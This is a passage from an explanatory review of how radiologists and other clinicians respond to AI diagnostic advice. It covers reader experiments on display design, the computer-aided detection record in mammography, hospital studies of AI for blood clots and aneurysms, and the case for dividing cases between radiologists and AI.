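| Five diagnoses, ranked and compared | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the ranked list but not the comparison with the brief answer, because radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the brief answer.

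Part of the gain came from better advice, because the model was right more often when it had to reason step by step. The step-by-step group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for this. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the patients for whom all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. For those patients, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list.

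The evidence against the ranked list is also imperfect because the groups faced different errors. The list's first entry was wrong for seven patients, while the step-by-step answer was wrong for only four. Still, a list of five possibilities may look complete and discourage radiologists from considering others. The model alone outperformed every group.

### Before or after the radiologist's own answer

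Radiologists who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should be less easily misled when it is wrong, but they may also benefit less when it is right. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers.

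The eight readers who saw the AI's output only after answering revised 70 of their 10,560 answers, even though they had disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand. Because they changed so few, their final accuracy of 90% must be within a percentage point of their accuracy without AI. The group that saw the AI's output from the start scored 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%.

Accuracy varied so little partly because 93% of the findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the answers agreed with the AI in the group that saw its output from the start, compared with 65% in the other group.

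Some of the AI's influence came from a small red triangle that appeared beside scores of 60% or more. The radiologists could already see the score for every finding, so the triangle added almost no information. The group that saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings scored just below 60% and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 points. The other group, who had mostly settled their answers before any triangle appeared, reported 25% and 40%, a difference of 15 points, evidently because the findings above the line were somewhat easier to see. That leaves about 13 points attributable to the triangle.

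For findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| AI shown after a first answer | 94% | 66% |

Showing the AI's output from the start raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If q is the AI's accuracy, showing the output from the start is better than delaying it when 2q > 4(1 − q), or when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The same calculation for boxes and typical examples gives a threshold of 25%. These thresholds are rough, because differences of two to four points are within the margin of error, but they show why a delay that reduces errors with a poor AI can lower radiologists' accuracy with a good one.

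Another drawback of the delay was that radiologists who had answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful, though they spent no more time on each case.

Readers in Pesapane's mammography experiment changed their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Even after giving their own answer first, they moved towards the AI's wrong category in about a third of cases. They had a single grade to change, while the veterinary radiologists had to go back over a form with 33 findings. The effort of changing an answer may matter as much as whether readers answer before or after seeing the AI's output.

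AI output can also be shown after the radiologist has finished the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a program that compares completed reports with its own reading of the X-ray. The program can't influence the first reading, but it found so many discrepancies that an external radiologist had to review them.

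### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Radiologists who fear lawsuits may be reluctant to overrule an AI when its label stays in the patient's record. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in their chest X-ray experiment with deliberately wrong labels. In one session, the radiologists believed the label would stay in the record, and in another that it would not. In a third, they believed it would stay, and a box outlined the suspected cancer on every X-ray labelled "Abnormal".

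| What happened to the label | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Two of the differences were statistically significant. Deleting the label reduced unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.03), and adding boxes reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04). Each difference amounts to only two or three readings, because few X-rays had wrong labels. The effect of keeping a record could be larger at work, where radiologists can be sued.

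The result for boxes is odd because the AI had called the X-rays with missed cancers normal, so those X-rays had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement. The comparison between kept and deleted labels is fairer because the order of those two sessions varied.

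Boxes also helped radiologists find more of the cancers that the AI had labelled correctly (p < 0.001), though they again had the advantage of being shown last. Taib and colleagues found that showing many marks also slows readers down.

### When the software stays silent

In selective prediction, software withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, which could limit any harm from wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians, who were not radiologists. The clinicians used chest X-rays, test results and notes to choose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none.

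Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had chosen to hide. The table covers only the predictions chosen for hiding, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
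|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Overall accuracy was still lower than with no AI, and although that difference could be due to chance, the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Avoiding unneeded treatments may not make up for leaving a patient's pneumonia untreated.

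The experiment also gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would miss some.

The clinicians had been warned not to read anything into a hidden prediction. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a hidden prediction to mean that the condition was absent.

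That inference would be sensible with other software. AuntMinnie's *AI proves useful for confirming negative findings on chest x-rays* describes a program that scores each finding from 1 to 10 and displays only scores of 6 or more. A blank therefore means a low score, which is evidence against disease. The inference fails when a program also leaves the screen blank for uncertain cases, as in this invented example with 1,000 patients.

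| Program's assessment | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease likely | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Unsure | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Disease unlikely | 10 | 790 | 1% |

If the screen is blank for both of the last two groups, 40 of those 900 patients have the disease, or about 4%. But for the 100 patients the program was unsure about, the risk is about seven times as high.

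Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen distracted clinicians from the missing ones. When the AI shows heart failure as likely, a doctor already has a reason for the patient's breathlessness and may think less about pneumonia.

Experience with AI might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used AI at work and by two among those who had. The second group also included more doctors and older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

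Hiding predictions can also deprive people of good advice. In simulations from *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding doubtful predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate. Simulations of this method usually assume that when a prediction is hidden, people decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found that assumption to be wrong.

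### Saying that the AI is unsure

Software can instead mark a result as uncertain and flag the case for careful review by the radiologist. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest xray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals*, researchers who had introduced a chest X-ray program recommend treating its uncertain results as alerts for review, not as negative examinations.

A display presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026 does something similar for mammograms. It sorts them into three zones (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*). In two zones, the AI's positive or negative prediction is reliable, and in the third, the display advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

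| | Sensitivity | Share of negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the uncertainty display | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall doesn't say how many radiologists, if any, tested the display, or whether the 95% comes from radiologists who used it or was calculated from the AI's output. One of the researchers, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital, said that larger reader studies are needed, which suggests that at least a small one was done.

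The display raised sensitivity by 33 points but produced no statistically significant change in specificity or AUC. This is surprising, because finding so many more cancers without more false alarms should also raise the AUC. A small sample could explain it. The cases were also unlike ordinary screening, since a third of the unassisted negative results were wrong. The display is a promising answer to the problem of silence, but these figures don't establish that it makes radiologists more accurate.

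### Editing a report that the AI has drafted

A radiologist who sees a probability still has to decide what to write, whereas a draft report already contains those decisions. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares the radiologist's job when working from a draft to that of a senior doctor checking a trainee's work.

Presenting the AI's output as a draft report changes which errors are easy to make. A 40% chance of a nodule might appear in the draft as a confident sentence or not at all, so the radiologist may not know that the AI was unsure. Rewriting the draft also takes more effort than accepting it. If the draft omits a finding, the radiologist has to notice that something is missing from a report that looks complete.

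*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the form it filled in. Six trainee radiologists and two medical students reported on the same 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. They first typed a report, then filled in a blank form, and finally edited a form that the AI had completed. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The kappa in the table measures agreement with six expert radiologists.

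| | Kappa | Time per X-ray | Time looking at the X-ray, beginners | Time looking at the X-ray, experienced trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed report | 0.58 | 88 seconds | 28 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Blank form | 0.60 | 37 seconds | 17 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Form completed by the AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| AI alone | 0.81 | – | – | – |

The form accounted for most of the time saved, and the AI for most of the gain in accuracy. Without the blank form as a comparison, both effects would have appeared to come from the AI. Beginners and experienced trainees both reached 0.71 with the AI, about halfway between their average with the blank form and the AI's own score.

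All the readers used the AI last, so practice may have contributed to the gain. But they had barely improved between the first and second sessions, so practice probably doesn't explain all of it. Khoobi and colleagues had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it. That may be why the readers changed so many of its correct answers.

The beginners spent about half as long looking at the X-ray when the AI had completed the form as when it was blank. There were only four beginners, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, they became more accurate while checking the X-ray less, which would be dangerous with a less accurate AI.

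Other studies of drafts leave out at least one of these comparisons. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* appears to be a later account of the trial in *From Bench to Bedside*. It adds reviewers' agreement with junior radiologists' reports, a measure closer to accuracy than writing quality is. Agreement averaged 4.30 with drafts and 4.14 without. In a study covered by *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, drafts reduced reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for a widening of the central chest from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model.

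Some evaluations score AI-drafted reports but not the edited versions. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes one in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of unedited AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. Editing drafts this close to radiologists' reports could plausibly make them better than both the unedited drafts and the radiologists' own reports, but that evaluation didn't test this.

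Other studies mainly measure speed. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists said that reading a CT scan and writing the report took 13 minutes with an editable draft and 26 without one. The paper leaves diagnostic accuracy to a separate evaluation.

The largest comparison comes from Aidoc, which sells AI to hospitals. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the company's preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases for First Read, a program that drafts reports. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as First Read drafts.

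| | Discrepancies without First Read | Discrepancies with First Read | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 31% |

The blinding and the number of cases are strengths, and if the result holds, drafts prevent about two discrepancies in every 100 CT reports. But Aidoc has a direct interest in the outcome. First Read is still an investigational product, and Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had granted the chest X-ray version Breakthrough Device Designation, a status meant to speed up review. The published figures also don't show whether the cases read with First Read were chosen at random. If radiologists used it more often on simpler cases, those reports would have contained fewer discrepancies anyway.

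The results compare radiologists with and without First Read but don't include a score for the drafts alone, so it is unclear whether radiologists' edits removed many of the AI's errors or made the drafts worse. Aidoc could find out by having the same blinded reviewers score the unedited drafts.

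## Do the findings hold in hospitals?

Hospital radiologists reject some correct AI output, as radiologists do in reader studies. Software that does well in tests sometimes fails to make radiologists more accurate in hospitals. Researchers know much less about how often hospital radiologists accept the AI's mistakes, because hospitals rarely establish the correct answer for every scan.

### What a test leaves out

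Radiologists' decisions in a reader study don't affect patients' care. At work, a missed cancer can lead to a patient's death and a lawsuit, while a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy. Radiologists there also screen mostly healthy people, and they can compare a scan with earlier ones, ask a colleague, and get to know one AI program over months or years.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory search experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared half the time, 16% when one appeared 10% of the time and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time.

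Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among breast radiologists. Over nine months, they added the mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at one hospital. This raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

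The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy women, against 27% in the laboratory), though chance could explain the difference. Both changes are consistent with radiologists wanting stronger evidence before reporting something rare. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more careful with real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic.

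In a reader study, disease is equally common with and without AI, so its rarity doesn't directly favour either condition. But it does affect how likely a woman is to have cancer after an AI flags or clears her images, even if the AI consistently flags 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women.

| | Chance of cancer if the AI flags the case | Chance of cancer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half with cancer | 90% | 10% |
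| Screening, 5 in 1,000 with cancer | 4.3% | 0.06% |

A reader in the test has good reason to follow a flag, but a radiologist who followed flags in screening would recall 22 healthy women for each one with cancer. We may therefore learn little from a test about how readers treat flags at work.

Results conflict on whether radiologists do better in the clinic or in a test. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic. On average they had done better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a tendency for 10 Australian readers to do better in the test. They point out that in two earlier studies where radiologists did better in the clinic, the radiologists had CAD or extra images in the clinic but not in the test.

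The Australian result has its own weakness in how the cases were chosen. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader 10 cancers the reader had found at work and 10 the reader had missed. Clinical sensitivity on these cases was therefore close to 50% by design, and regression to the mean would raise it on a second reading in any setting.

Having the women's earlier mammograms affected readers' test ratings more than where they took the test. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, clinical and test readings agreed at 0.72 when readers took the test in their own clinic and 0.73 when they took it in a laboratory. Both figures are close to the 0.77 for another group that took the same test twice. Without the earlier mammograms, agreement was 0.69, and readers' ratings moved significantly further from their clinical ones.

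### The record of computer-aided detection

CAD for mammograms did well in early tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers diagnosed only after a screening mammogram had been reported as negative. The radiologists found 32.2% of these cancers without CAD and 42.1% with it. With CAD, they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. If both changes held in a population where five women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists would recall about 140 more healthy women for each extra cancer they found.

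The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

In a 2007 study, Fenton and colleagues examined the use of CAD in practice, covering 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities. Seven of the facilities adopted R2 ImageChecker, the program in the British trial. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, summarises the study as finding that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after they adopted CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened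 with CAD had cancer, so chance could explain the rise.

Those facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, included 25 facilities that had used CAD for an average of 27.5 months. Specificity fell much less, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) then tested whether old film images or inexperience with CAD explained the poor results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, they compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

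| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

CAD brought no benefit, even when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with it. The 107 radiologists who read with and without CAD found a smaller share of cancers when they used it, which fits the experiments in which readers missed cancers that CAD had not marked. But some of them used CAD at one workplace and not at another, so differences between workplaces may have contributed. At the study's overall cancer rate, their readings without CAD would have included only about 230 cancers. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about this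 result.

They also explain why the early tests misled people. Many of those tests measured how often CAD marked cancers on selected mammograms. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD could help a radiologist find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, but the radiologist would have to pick out that one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

The large randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers, so it didn't test whether CAD improves the performance of the reader who uses it. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. By then, CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

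### How today's software differs

A modern program's flags are far more likely to be right than CAD's were. A current program for blood clots in the lungs flags about one scan in nine, and radiologists confirm most of its flags. Many modern programs are also more accurate in tests than the typical reader, and some have succeeded in large trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (DocWire News, *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*), though the AI also helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

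Other modern programs have also disappointed, as CAD did. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham of an Aidoc program that detects bleeding in the brain. Across nearly 10,000 head CT scans from 2021, radiologists were less accurate with the program than without it, and they took longer to report scans that showed bleeding. Most reader studies, by contrast, found gains.

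False alarms may be part of the reason. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who had used another such program, fewer than one in five thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable. A third said the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the program's benefits. Respondents were also much more willing to trust the program when its result matched their own reading than when it didn't, but it can correct their mistakes only if they accept results that differ from theirs.

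### Blood clots in the lungs

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 CT scans taken from 2012 to 2024 in a large academic health system. Doctors had ordered the scans to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The system's eight sites introduced an AI program between August 2019 and July 2022, so only 62,915 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists are from the period with AI.

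When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious region. Otherwise it shows a grey indicator. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the program worked mainly as a second opinion.

| Share of all scans with AI | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported none |
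|---|---|---|
| AI detected a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI detected none | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The 97% figure is an average across radiologists, and the rate is about 98% when counted by scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones.

But a similar gap would appear if the radiologists had never seen the AI's output. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a clot. A radiologist and an AI work separately, each finds 94% of the clots and clears 99% of the other patients, and their errors are unrelated. The AI flags 1,030 patients, and the radiologist agrees on about 86% of them. The AI clears the other 8,970, and the radiologist agrees on about 98%. Most patients have no clot, so two reasonably accurate readers will nearly always agree when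 one of them finds nothing.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the radiologists were accurate, since they and the AI can both be wrong. They agreed that about 55,000 scans showed no clot. If 0.5% of those scans did show one, the radiologists and the AI would both have missed it on about 275 scans, and none of these would count as a disagreement. The study had no reference standard that could reveal such errors.

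### From 30% rejected to 12%

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI detected. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. A reader study that lasts a session or two is too short to show a change like this.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Pressure from hospitals to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits could also have led them to accept more of the AI's flags. Experts could help separate the explanations by rereading the disputed scans. If most of the flags that radiologists rejected in the first year were real clots, accepting more of them was an improvement.

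The AI may also have raised fewer false alarms in later years. If it flagged about 11% of scans throughout, radiologists accepting 18 more of every 100 flags should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet the researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot. That share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, however, which could have hidden a two-point rise.

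Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others rejected almost none. Part of this variation must be chance, because the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and so saw about seven positive results a year. Years of experience did not clearly predict how often radiologists agreed with the AI, nor did they predict who gained from AI in the chest X-ray experiment. Women accepted 88.4% of positive results and men 82.0% (p = 0.037).

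Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's picture for about a quarter of its alerts accepted 91% of its positive results. Those who did this least and those who did it most both accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who did it least were ignoring the AI, while those who did it most were checking it closely. If so, the same rate of agreement can come from very different behaviour.

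Death rates were roughly the same before and after radiologists began using the AI. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the AI's readings differed from the radiologists' on only about 3% of scans.

### What the follow-up scans can show

Second scans provide little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan was analyzed by AI, only 1,375 had another within 30 days. The published percentages imply that, among those 1,375, the radiologist alone had reported a clot on the first scan in about 48 patients, and the AI alone in about 26.

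| Who reported a clot on the first scan | Second scan: neither | Second scan: both | Second scan: radiologist only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only (about 48 patients) | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| AI only (about 26 patients) | 65% | 31% | 4% |

Patients diagnosed with a clot usually receive blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the second scan, so the 54% in the first row doesn't mean that radiologists were wrong in half of these cases. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again on only 36% of second scans. Similarly, a clot that appears after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag may be one the radiologist missed or a new one.

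The patients who returned were also unusual, since doctors tend to rescan people they are worried about. The follow-up data are more useful as evidence of how doctors respond when the radiologist and the AI disagree. About 9% of patients had a second scan when only the radiologist had reported a clot, compared with 3.5% when both had found none.

### Aneurysms that radiologists missed

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a prospective study at Northwell Health, a US health system, in which an Aidoc program looked for brain aneurysms on 3,856 CT scans. The radiologists reported the scans as usual without seeing the AI's results. The AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% and the radiologists 71.8%. When the AI reported an aneurysm, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the radiologists. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

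| | Scans with a real aneurysm found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 140 | 11 |
| AI | 165 | 46 |
| Either | 195 | Up to 57 |

The AI found 55 cases that the radiologists had not reported, which is the study's 39% gain. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* that the benefit was greatest for inpatients and emergency patients. AuntMinnie's *AANS* describes a study of 11,694 scans in which a different program also found aneurysms that radiologists had missed.

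The 39% is the most that radiologists at Northwell could have gained from the AI. To gain that much, they would have had to accept all 55 correct flags and reject as many as 46 false ones. False marks of this kind misled the inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The sensitivities are probably too high as well, because the figures fit a total of 195 aneurysm cases, which is the number that the radiologists or the AI found. That total would leave out any aneurysm that both missed.

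*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* found the opposite when it compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans. The two differed on 84% of scans, partly because they counted as agreeing only if they matched on the number, size and location of nodules. A chest radiologist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original report on all but two scans. A single reviewer may favour a colleague's way of reading, but a tool with this record would give radiologists little reason to change their reports.

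Doctors using AI can also find more abnormalities without finding more disease. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomised trial of chest CT in people having voluntary health checks. The detection rate for nodules was 52.9% with AI and 32.6% without it. Doctors recommended more follow-up scans in the AI group but had diagnosed no lung cancers in either group by the time of the report.

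### Correct flags rejected and wrong output accepted

The best hospital evidence that radiologists give AI too little weight comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study of 54,991 women. When a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the third is the product of the first two.

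| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |

Radiologists recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, yet they found twice as many cancers per 100 flags. Invasive cancer was also more common among women recalled after an AI flag, at 13%, than among those recalled after one radiologist's flag, at about 3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

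This is consistent with the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues reported for chest X-rays, but it doesn't prove that it happened here. The radiologists may have recognised nearly all the real cancers among the AI's flags and correctly dismissed the rest. The researchers plan to check how many of the women who weren't recalled later developed cancer.

There is less hospital evidence on whether radiologists accept wrong AI output, and it seems to conflict with the experiments, in which readers often overlooked cancers that the software had missed. In the pulmonary embolism study, about 15% of the clots that radiologists reported were on scans the AI had cleared, so a negative result didn't stop them from looking. But nobody knows how many more clots they would have found on those scans without the AI.

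A hospital could find out by withholding the AI's output on randomly chosen scans and having experts reread a sample of all scans, including those on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the program to estimate how it changed radiologists' skill and patients' health. That could replace random withholding, but experts would still need to reread the sample.

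## Should cases be divided between radiologist and AI instead of read together?

For chest X-rays, dividing the cases between radiologists and AI seems better than having radiologists read all of them with AI, at least while radiologists use the AI's predictions as poorly as they did in the experiment with 227 radiologists. But this conclusion comes from calculations on past readings. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI was used only to determine whether a second radiologist would read it too.

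### Choosing a reader for each case

A hospital that has an AI prediction for an X-ray can accept the prediction, send the X-ray to a radiologist without it, or send the radiologist both. Agarwal and colleagues call this choice delegation. In their analysis, the hospital looks at the AI's prediction and picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × expected error + cost of the radiologist's time

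Here m is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. Errors are counted in missed diagnoses, and a false alarm counts as a fraction of one. The researchers inferred that fraction, typically about half, from the radiologists' own follow-up recommendations. A radiologist's time costs $10 per patient, roughly what the experiment paid, with or without AI, because radiologists took about as long either way. The AI's prediction is free.

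The right value for m, the cost of a missed diagnosis, is debatable, so the researchers solved the problem for a wide range of values. If a miss costs $100, paying a radiologist $10 per case is worthwhile only where they prevent the equivalent of at least one miss in every 10 cases, while at $10,000 per miss, preventing one in 1,000 is enough.

If a radiologist combined the AI's prediction with the other evidence correctly, the hospital would have no reason to hide the prediction. It would let the AI read some cases alone to save time and have the radiologist read the rest with the AI's prediction.

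### The solution for airspace opacity

When a missed airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, whether radiologists update correctly on its prediction or behave as they did in the experiment. If they updated correctly, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases at a cost of $10,000, and a radiologist who sees its prediction would decide the rest. If they behaved as in the experiment, a radiologist would take part in only 51% of cases even when a miss is extremely costly, usually without seeing the prediction.

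At such costs, the $10 hardly matters. The AI gets the other 49% of cases because its decisions on them are better, not because they are cheaper. The 21% is different because a correct updater would make the same decisions as the AI on those cases and so would add nothing.

A radiologist who reads every case without AI takes 2.8 minutes per patient and makes errors equivalent to 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. Dividing cases between the radiologist and AI in the way that minimizes errors would reduce these errors and save about $4.90 per case. The gains are similar when compared with a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction for every case.

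No radiologist worked under this division, so the gains are predictions. The analysis also covers one finding at a time. If the AI decides whether there is an airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same image for a broken rib, the hospital may save little time. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach best suits cases where the treating doctor has one finding in mind.

### Why the AI wins where it is confident

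Suppose an AI with accurate probabilities gives each of 100 patients a 5% chance of disease. Calling them all healthy produces five errors. A radiologist who found four of the five diseased patients but raised six false alarms among the other 95 would make seven errors, one missed case and six false alarms. If the AI instead gives each patient a 50% chance, following it is no better than tossing a coin, and almost anything the radiologist can see will help.

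The chest X-ray data follow this pattern. When the AI's prediction was below 20%, the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists, even those who saw the prediction. When the AI was unsure, unaided radiologists did best. This appears to result from the updating errors described earlier, so better training or a better display could change which arrangement works best.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied the same pattern in a larger experiment outside medicine, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They asked 1,501 members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the language model GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. The table shows estimated accuracy at three levels of that probability.

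| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone correct | People shown the probability correct |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

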